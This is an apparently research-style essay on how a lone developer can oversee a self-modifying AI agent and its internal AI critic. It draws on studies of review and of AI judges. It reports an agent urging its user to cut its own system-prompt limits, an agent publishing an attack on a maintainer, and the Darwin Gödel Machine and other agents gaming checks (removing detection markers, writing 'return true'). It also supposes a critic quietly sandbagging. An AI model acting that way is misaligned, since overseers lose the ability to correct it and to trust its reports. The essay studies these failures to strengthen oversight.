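A language model can produce a fluent argument for removing its own restrictions, and a lone developer may have nobody else to discuss it with. To guard against a similar risk, Anthropic lets the model that reviews Claude Code's actions see the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, a version that could also read the explanations and the output of the agent's tools was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A human judge may be harder to persuade than a model, but reads the agent's explanations all day.

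The closest evidence on people comes from a study of AI companions, agents that their users treat as friends or partners. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects without running the software. Four were companions, four were assistants built on similar mechanisms, one served as both, and three were reusable components. The researchers then interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. All ten were women aged 19 to 37, nine described their agents as romantic partners, and six had no programming experience before they started.

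The study of the code found that a limit holds reliably only if the program enforces it. The assistant Sentient, for example, has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. The assistant GAIA has only a prompt instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, which works as long as the model follows it. A user can't tell the two kinds of limit apart in conversation.

Many of the interviewees' own controls were advisory. One woman relied on an informal understanding that her agent would consult her, and had to ask for a correction after it revealed her occupation in a forum post. Another switched her agent to read-only permissions after an accident in which it modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues note that enforced limits tended to appear after something had gone wrong.

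A third interviewee removed limits after her agent complained that her system prompt was too controlling and resembled an instruction manual. "At his strong suggestion, I deleted a lot of the system prompt," she told the interviewers. She kept the right to step in when the agent made mistakes with its tools or memory, and she reported no harm from the deletion. Feng and colleagues don't regard it as harmful in itself. The agent may even have been right, since long prompts can be clumsy. She had also seen how other users did things, so its request wasn't the only influence. The case is still worrying because the push to cut the agent's instructions came partly from the agent, and she described the change as a joint decision with an independent partner. Someone who values such a relationship may have a stake in the ruling.

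Developers of coding agents may be less attached to them, and ten interviews can't show how often developers give way. A developer may have given way if the only recorded reason for deleting a limit came from the agent. It helps to ask who first suggested the deletion, and whether any event other than the agent's request had shown the limit was a problem.

### Never looking at all

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

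The operator denied ordering the attack and wrote, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting." According to the statement, which Shambaugh reproduced in a post archived by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had told the agent to blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. They would therefore see posts only after publication. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the article appeared, the operator told the agent to be more professional and left it running for another six days.

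The agent's personality file included an instruction not to "stand down" and an invitation to edit the file, provided that the agent told the user. The operator could not say when the "stand down" line, or another about championing free speech, had been added. The rule about telling the user was of little use because nobody was keeping track of the edits.

All this depends on the word of an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. If the operator approved it, the case is an ordinary bad decision and doesn't belong in this section.

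An owner who never reads the objections overrules none of them, so a count of zero overruled objections doesn't show that the owner is paying attention. Recorded approvals may not help either. Kantamneni mentions a second autonomous lab of his in which the principal investigator's signature was found to be forged on documents over six sessions. An outsider can ask the owner to describe the last few objections and explain each ruling. An owner who has been reading them can usually answer, at least roughly.

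### What builders' own reports can establish

Kantamneni and Meiklejohn had access to their own logs, and both published details that embarrass them. Reports like theirs are good evidence that a failure happens, and they often show the mechanism better than an outsider could, but they can't show how often it happens. Developers who never noticed a failure can't report it, those who noticed one may keep quiet, and those whose rulings went well have little of interest to write about.

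Kantamneni acknowledges that his three failures are the ones HIVE eventually diagnosed, and that others may have gone unnoticed. The study covers one project, one operator and one family of models, and the same man gave the instructions, classified the results and wrote the paper. Measuring how common careless rulings are would require studying a larger group of people.

### What a high overrule rate can mean

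Physicians are the best-studied group that rules on a machine's objections. When they prescribe a drug, hospital software may warn them about the dose, an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and they can usually override the warning. Unlike a lone developer, they rarely designed the alerts, but they too save time by overriding them.

Clinicians override most alerts when entering orders. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, and inappropriate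 overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Much of the variation depends on the kind of alert, as *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broad review of patient safety, also concluded.

Three studies show that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the judgement behind the overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts in a Korean emergency department. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, and *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

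| Study | Kind of alert | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Mostly dose and kidney function | 92.9% | 95.8% (340 of 355) |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* | Drug interactions | 60% | 68.2% (338 of 496) |
| *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% (85 of 289) |

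The physicians with the highest override rate made the most defensible overrides, and a reader could not have predicted the last column from the one before it. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, because the Korean study deliberately chose types of alert that physicians often override, and the primary-care study took its sample from the clinicians who overrode most.

The Korean figures also show how this can happen. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Physicians responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92.4%), but someone who ignored every alert without reading it would have been right about 354 (92.7%). When nearly all objections are unsound, overall accuracy can't distinguish a careful judge from someone who ignores every objection. Responses to the 28 relevant alerts do show the difference. Physicians heeded 13 of them, so they did better than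 someone who never looked, but they overrode 15, more than half of the warnings that mattered.

It is therefore hard to tell bad alerts from careless judges, and bad alerts may help to make judges careless. Park and colleagues suggest that physicians who receive many irrelevant warnings begin to override them by habit, even when a warning is sound. Similarly, a developer whose critic objects to trivia may be right to overrule it 39 times, then overrule a sound fortieth objection out of habit.

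Overrides can be hard to count correctly. The Korean hospital's log listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden. A review of the patients' records raised the number to 355, largely because physicians had often cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. A developer can likewise uphold an objection on Monday and let the same change through on Wednesday. Anyone counting upheld objections should check whether the developer later allowed the change.

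The developer in the invented month overruled 40 of 50 objections (80%), almost exactly the pooled rate for drug-interaction alerts. To find out whether the critic or the developer was at fault, someone would have to judge a sample of those 40 on their merits, preferably without knowing how the developer had ruled. One reviewer may not be enough. In the Korean study, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the cases with the full medical records. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the physician had responded well.

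## Judging how far the internal critic can be relied on

As the hospital alerts showed, a developer who overrules most objections may be careless or may have a poor critic. Recent experiments give some idea of how often AI critics are wrong and what makes their mistakes worse. Most used short tasks, and several did not involve code, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a particular agent's critic will perform.

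### False objections and missed faults

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs and asked whether each program met a written requirement. When the models also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix, they rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. A developer could reasonably ignore a critic that rejects correct work this often.

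The true rate is probably much lower. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, which rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Farrag also found that one set of tests in the benchmark defined its checks but never ran them, so 252 faulty programs had passed. When Farrag compared the disputed programs with their requirements, many supposedly false objections proved right. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. These rates are somewhat too low because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs the models had rejected.

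A rate of 5.9% can produce many unsound objections, because most changes are harmless. Suppose 10 of the 200 changes in the invented month were harmful. A critic that objected to 5.9% of the other 190 would raise about 11 unsound objections, so even if it caught all ten harmful changes, about half its objections would be wrong. But the developer would have been right to overrule all 40 objections only if the critic had objected to about 21% of the harmless changes. A poor critic could do that, but the rate is well above Farrag's corrected average.

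Farrag's models missed only about 1% of faulty programs, but those programs were short and most of the faults were planted. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a harder test in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They collected 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run code, reviewed every change at three levels of effort.

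The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. More effort helped. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes. The rates for wrong changes are uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Even so, Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate, although two of them work for a company whose tool uses AI review as a gate.

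Their experiment is closer to a self-modifying agent's situation than Farrag's is, because a change often reaches the critic only after passing the automatic tests, so any remaining faults are ones those tests don't catch. A developer could estimate a critic's miss rate by running it on old changes that passed every check and later had to be undone.

### Favouring familiar work

In a self-modifying agent, the same model often writes the change and reviews it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared each answer's rank from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than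 the other models did, and all eight showed the bias.

The bias can extend to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in 9,312 comparisons. No model judged its own text, but an answer still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family favouritism in Claude and GPT judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

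Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from objecting. The closest evidence on objections comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children. In 7,489 judgements, models were less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were.

Some researchers think studies have exaggerated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports seven comparisons in which a corrected measure cut apparent self-preference by at least 59%, although a clear preference remained in some. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then score one another's choices. Self-preference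 disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that mostly gave just two adjacent scores.

Favouritism therefore probably depends partly on a model reading text in its own style, as it does when it reviews its own code. However, little of this evidence comes from code, and a few percentage points of leniency would matter less than the miss rates in the Django study. A bigger worry about using the same model to write and review code is that it may be unable to detect in review the problems it missed while writing.

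### Shared blind spots

Developers often add reviewers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This helps less when the reviewers miss the same things.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes, and any one of them can block a change. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of harmful changes get past all three.

Now suppose that all three reviewers share a blind spot that covers 10% of harmful changes. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it misses all of that 10% and one ninth of the remaining 90%. If the misses outside the blind spot are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%, which is more than twelve times the earlier share.

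| Number of reviewers | Harmful changes all of them miss, if misses are independent | Harmful changes all of them miss, with a 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% |

Adding three more reviewers of the same kind lowers the share of harmful changes that get past review only from 10.1% to 10.0%. A single reviewer of a different kind would help far more, even if it were a poor one. If a fourth reviewer missed 40% of harmful changes, but its misses were independent of the others', only about 4% would get past all four.

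AI models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, on 400 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

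The researchers convert this overlap into an effective number of reviewers, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the models always err together. The three models had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent reviewers.

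Kohli (2026) got a similar result with nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five provided 90% of that. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagreed about some of these items, so a few of the errors may be defensible.

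### Giving way when the developer argues back

A developer who disagrees with an objection will often reply to the critic, which may then withdraw the objection. A withdrawn objection looks better in the records than an overruled one, but the critic may have withdrawn it only because the developer insisted.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models abandon correct answers more often when a user replies with an opposing argument than when they see both answers side by side and choose between them. The eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the conflicting answers came from another model. GPT-4.1 abandoned correct answers 23.5% of the time after a user's reply and 13.4% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. Only GPT-4o mini was clearly less likely to switch answers after a user's reply.

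When users stated what the answer should be without giving an argument, the models abandoned correct answers 75.7% of the time on average. They also dropped most of their wrong answers, but the side-by-side comparison was better for overall accuracy. These models are old, and newer ones may change their answers less readily.

Critics can back down to other models too. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, paired a reviewer with a critic that checked its reviews. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code. The critic then dropped its objection, and the final review didn't mention the bug.

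A developer who thinks an objection is wrong can present the objection and the reply side by side in a new session, without saying who wrote which. The original objection should stay on the record even if the critic later withdraws it. Otherwise, the monthly report will leave out the objection and won't record an overruling.

### When the agent can change its own critic

All of these weaknesses affect AI reviewers in ordinary software projects. A self-modifying agent may also be able to change the critic, or the measure the critic uses to judge it.

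The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and, as Razzhigaev and colleagues note, chooses which versions to keep by their benchmark results. In 2025 its developers reported trying to stop it from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version scored well on this by removing the markers used to detect the false claims, without fixing the problem. The agent need not have intended to deceive, because a process that rewards a score will also reward edits that break the scoring.

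Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a slower version of this danger. An agent that can change how it learns could gradually give less weight to human correction and more to success at its task. It would still pass tests of its present behaviour, but later corrections would have less and less effect. This is a position paper supported only by a small synthetic study, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

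An agent can also become less safe without any change to its critic. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up a memory of how they had completed harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many the agents carried out. The models' weights stayed the same throughout.

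The agents became less safe once they had memories, with all seven models and on all three safety tests. On a test of harmful web tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out 37% of requests before and 50% afterwards. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 17% to 23%. The extra text alone didn't explain the change, since the GPT-4o agent carried out 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with equally long instructions.

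Their explanation is that the memories record how to get things done but not when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

A critic that reviews one change at a time is unlikely to catch this decline, because each memory is harmless on its own and the harm comes from their combined effect on later behaviour. To detect it, the developer has to give the whole agent the same safety test at regular intervals and compare the results, as Zhao and colleagues did every 20 steps in one of their experiments. The agent shouldn't be able to change the test or remember its questions.

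### Objections that nobody voices

A critic's record contains only the objections that a model states. In principle, a model could object to some work and do it badly without saying so. For example, it might complete 16% of a set of hard coding tasks, but only 10% when the same tasks are described as part of a project that conflicts with its principles.

When an AI system deliberately does poor work instead of openly refusing, the developer gets no explanation to evaluate. The poor work could pass for ordinary failure, and the record contains no objection.

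A critic that held back in this way might examine some changes less thoroughly and approve them. None of the experiments described above tested for this. A lone developer could test for it by planting the same faults in changes with different descriptions and comparing how many the critic catches. A small test would not be enough, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% requires roughly 490 separate items under each description. Using the same items under both descriptions would reduce that number.

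An easier precaution is to give the agent an explicit way to decline a task and state its reason. This won't reveal every reservation, but it removes one possible reason for the agent to express them through bad work.

### Four ways to improve a critic

Choosing a reviewer from a different model family should reduce favouritism, but switching to another company's model does little by itself to prevent shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 between three Gemini models from one company. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of reviewers, from 1.9 to 3.8.

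Independent reviewers can still be inaccurate, however. On one set of questions, the three leading models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time by majority vote, against 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven, but the mixed group did better on another set. A weak model is probably more useful as an extra reviewer whose objections someone has to answer than as an equal vote that can cancel a strong model's objection.

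Extra reviewers also raise more false objections. If three reviewers each object to 5.9% of harmless changes, and their mistakes are independent, 16.7% of those changes will draw at least one objection. The extra reviews cost little, since the smallest model in the Django study carried out 270 for $1.23.

Another safeguard is to keep the critic in files that the agent cannot write to. These should include the critic's instructions, thresholds and logs, and the code that selects what it reads. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why this matters, but the evidence that write protection works comes mostly from reasoning about the design. For example, Razzhigaev and colleagues protect Ouroboros's governing files from ordinary edits but don't report a test of how much difference this makes. Write protection also wouldn't have prevented the decline that Zhao and colleagues observed, because an agent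 that learns from experience has to be able to write to its own memory.

Not telling the critic who wants a change also helps, because labels affect models' judgement. Chae and colleagues told models that a set of story choices was "your own selection" or that it came from another language model. The first label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models favoured answers attributed to experts over those attributed to other people, and preferred both to answers attributed to AI. No experiment here tested a label such as "the owner wants this by Friday", but the way models yield to users suggests that the critic would judge better without one. Hiding names doesn't remove favouritism, though. The models Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even when authorship was hidden,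 and did so slightly less when it was revealed.

The best-supported improvement is to require the critic to give a reason that someone else can check. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the inputs 35 and 21 and showed that the program would keep calling itself with the same numbers, which a developer can confirm in seconds. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

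The drawback was that false objections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. The developer should also test a proposed fix before using it. When the models objected to programs in which Farrag had found no defect, 28.9% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

Qiu and Gill changed the rules after their critic withdrew a sound objection. The critic could still raise a concern without proof, but the reviewer then had to cite code that confirmed or refuted it. On 100 real code changes, this raised the system's F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533. F1 combines the share of known problems found with the share of findings that are correct. Both shares were judged against comments from human reviewers, who can miss problems.

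When the critic gives a checkable reason for its verdict, that reason is evidence about the code, but much weaker evidence about what produced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that models almost never mentioned the labels that had shifted their judgements. A developer should therefore check the reason against the code, but not treat it as an account of how the critic reached its verdict.

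### Why a better critic can still be ignored

A lone developer controls all four improvements. Like the owner of Ouroboros, the developer can replace an unwelcome reviewer and edit files closed to the agent. The developer also decides what the critic learns about each change. A checkable reason is the hardest to dismiss because anyone who sees it can run the failing example, but often only the developer sees it.

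Suppose a critic catches half of all harmful changes, and its developer upholds one objection in five regardless of merit, the same proportion as in the invented month. Together they stop 10% of harmful changes. With a critic that catches every harmful change, they would stop 20%, and the other 80% would still go live even though the critic's objection to each was correct and on file.

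## Deciding which changes need a second person

A developer who might ignore a good critic could let someone else rule on the critic's objections. The old legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* (nobody should be judge in their own case) would require this every time. The law professor Adrian Vermeule traces the maxim to Roman law in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). An English court relied on it in 1610 to hold that a college of physicians that could punish unlicensed practice could not be both judge and party.

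Vermeule considers the maxim a misleading half-truth, because public institutions judge their own causes all the time. Many legislatures set their members' pay, and each justice of the US Supreme Court decides alone whether to step aside from a case. He argues that such arrangements are often right, because impartiality has drawbacks. An impartial judge may be expensive or know too little about the subject. People with a stake in a decision also have a reason to act, while a disinterested body may do nothing. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, because everyone who could decide has a stake.

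Much of this applies to a lone developer. No outsider knows the agent as well as the developer does, and a competent reviewer will usually want to be paid. A developer who had to wait for approval of all 200 changes in the hypothetical month would probably make fewer improvements, including fewer safety fixes.

Vermeule still recommends precautions against self-judging, but only while the benefits of each outweigh its drawbacks, and he recommends considering what other protection already exists. The US Congress sets its own pay, but voters can remove its members, and a pay rise can't take effect until after an election. A lone developer doesn't answer to voters. The practical task is therefore to choose which rulings someone other than the developer should make, and that depends partly on how much a second person would add.

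### What a second reader adds

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the software. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examines this practice in four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the image-processing libraries VTK and ITK. For each folder of code, the study compares the share of changes that had been reviewed with the number of faults fixed in the six months after release, allowing for other influences such as earlier faults and the number of occasional contributors.

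Components with more of their changes reviewed tended to have fewer faults, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 18% of fully reviewed components (222 of 1,201) still had faults after release, compared with 23% of the others (32 of 138), and that difference could be due to chance.

Another of their results is closer to the sole arbiter's position because it concerns changes that passed through the review system with only the author's approval. In Qt 5.0.0, the statistical model predicted five faults in a component where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes, and few components had that many. But self-approval had no significant effect in the other two releases tested, and the model rounded its predictions up to whole faults.

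A lack of discussion was associated with more faults in all three of those releases. A second person's approval may therefore be worth little unless that person engages with the change. McIntosh's extended version of the work, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, also found a link between the reviewers' expertise and software quality.

Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, studied far more projects in less detail. The sample covered 2,881 GitHub projects and 354,548 pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to accept, or "merge". Among otherwise similar projects, ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 3.02% more reported problems and 1.70% more security faults. These effects are small, since half the projects had merged no more than two pull requests without review.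 Thompson also estimated the number of security faults with a machine-learning model, because there were nearly half a million problem reports, too many to label by hand.

Neither study can show that review caused the difference. Nine of Qt's fault-prone components belonged to a subsystem that developers had begun before the project adopted its review tool, in an area with lax rules. New, experimental code might have had more faults even with careful review. Thompson tried to isolate the effect of review by comparing projects before and after they adopted it. Security problems may have fallen in projects that already had many of them, but the total number of reported problems may have risen. A rise could mean that the software got worse or that more people were looking for problems.

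Some projects require a second person to review every change. The Chromium browser project, for instance, requires approval from a reviewer who knows the relevant code. Security faults still get through such reviews. Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied how this happened in the related Chromium OS project in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021).

A second reader therefore probably helps, though the benefit varies and is often modest. This is a better reason to have an outsider review changes where one missed fault would do serious damage than to send them every renamed variable.

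### Agents' changes that nobody else reads

When AI agents write changes, often no second person reviews them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had been reviewed only by AI systems. A human reviewer took part in about 16%.

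That figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work. Some of these reviewers may have been the people who gave the agent the task, so a human review does not necessarily involve a second person.

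Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted only merged work, and only reviews and comments from people other than the author. In two collections of pull requests from June and July 2025, 79% and 49% of the agents' merged changes had no such reviews or comments. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges in the first collection, so the 79% figure is better evidence of how people used Codex than of agents in general. Among contributors with no formal standing in a project, humans' work was reviewed 83% of the time and agents' work 64%.

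Changes to the software that tests and installs a program deserve particular attention, because passing an automatic check proves very little if the change altered that check. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 43% and 56% of agents' changes to both a program and its testing and installation software were accepted without anyone else's review or comment, usually within about half an hour. The figure for human authors was 19%. The 56% and 19% figures are rough, since each comes from about 80 changes.

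Elsewhere, maintainers treated agents' work more strictly. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers merged only 12% of agents' pull requests that lacked another person's approval, compared with 61% of those from humans. They seem to have trusted colleagues they knew and held agents to the formal approval rule.

The consequences of merging agents' work are also mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to merged changes and had people check a sample of the matches. Among changes from the same period, 3.7% of agents' changes needed a fix within 30 days, against 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) instead counted changes that were fully undone within 90 days. By that measure, Codex did about twice as well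 as humans, an agent called Devin did somewhat worse, and three others were about level. Yet Codex had the highest rate of later fixes among the five agents in *Who Finishes the Job?*.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all projects, reviewed changes needed slightly fewer fixes. When they compared changes within the same project, the result reversed, and a change with ten times as many review comments and verdicts had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because reviewers spend more effort on changes that look troublesome. A lone developer who sends only the riskiest changes to an outsider will probably see the same pattern, which wouldn't prove that the outsider is useless.

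Most of these changes date from 2025, and several of the studies draw on the same large collection, AIDev, so they don't independently confirm each other. The studies also cover established projects, where a second person was usually available, while a developer working at home with one account and one agent may have nobody to ask.

### More people without a second reader

A developer in that position might look for a helper. That can go badly, as it did with XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. Other accounts, which now look like part of the same plan, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Collin had written publicly about long-term mental health problems and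 had little time for the work. Jia Tan gradually became a maintainer who could publish new versions.

In early 2024 two of those versions contained a back door that could have let its makers run commands on affected computers. Part of it was disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable packages but not in the public code, so someone who had read every change in the repository could still have missed it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

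Collin had gained a colleague, but Jia Tan could publish releases without anyone else's agreement. When two people can each publish alone, an attacker or a careless colleague has two ways to get a harmful change released. Similarly, more harmful changes get through when either of two people can overrule a critic. A lone developer who wants a check on their own judgement should therefore give the second person the power to refuse changes, but not to make or publish them.

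Peter Steinberger started the agent OpenClaw alone as a weekend project in November 2025, and within months it had several maintainers. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), it had more than 80,000 commits by 26 August 2026, or nearly 300 a day. GitHub interviewed Steinberger and six other maintainers, some of whom had become maintainers through security work or by helping users. Even if those seven had divided the commits equally, each would have had about 40 a day to read.

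They coped partly by using AI to review the AI-written submissions. They also asked contributors for evidence such as screenshots of tests and transcripts of their conversations with the agent. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a contributor's changes it had merged, and some people copied others' submissions to raise their count. A long record of accepted work is some evidence of skill, but Jia Tan also had one before adding a backdoor to XZ Utils.

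StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to computer systems, had three engineers on its AI team and chose not to have a second reader. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes the team's two rules: humans must not write code or review it. The engineers write specifications and realistic descriptions of what a customer might do. They hide the descriptions from the coding agents and use AI to judge how often the finished software would satisfy the customer. To test at scale, they built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs.

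The hidden descriptions are a useful safeguard, because agents had earlier passed ordinary tests by writing `return true`, a line that reports success whatever the program has done. But Stanford Law School points out that the agents and the AI judge may share blind spots, and no human reads the code that both have approved. Having three engineers doesn't fix this if all three follow a rule against reading the code.

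*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that approval by AI agents is enough for the vast majority of changes, including bug fixes and "dependency updates", and that requiring more is wasteful. The miss rates in the Django study make this doubtful for difficult changes, but it may well be true of most small ones. Dependency updates are a poor example, however, because the XZ Utils back door would have arrived as one for anyone whose software relied on it. The type of work is therefore an unreliable guide to which changes need a second person. The consequences of a wrong approval matter more, including whether the developer can repair the damage afterwards.

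### Changes that survive being undone

A developer can usually restore an old file in seconds, but an agent may keep behaving as though the file were still different. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a way to think about this. The paper divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. Tallam then gives each layer a "governance load", a score for how hard it is to supervise:

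*g* = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*)

Here *μ* is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* is how easily someone can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily people can observe the layer. Each runs from 0 to 1. The constant *ε*, set at 0.05, keeps the score finite when a layer is impossible to observe.

For memory, Tallam uses *μ* = 0.70, *c* = 0.80, *r* = 0.35 and *o* = 0.55. The numerator is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364 and the denominator is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, so memory scores 0.61. The self-description changes more often than memory but scores only 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore the old text. Changes to the weights score 0.90.

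Tallam chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them, so a developer shouldn't base a decision on the scores alone. The formula is more useful for comparing precautions. If reliable backups raised the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.90, its load would fall from 0.61 to about 0.09. A developer who can't find an outside reviewer can still make more changes easy to undo.

Tallam also ran a small experiment on reversal. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured short, decisive answers, then let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style.

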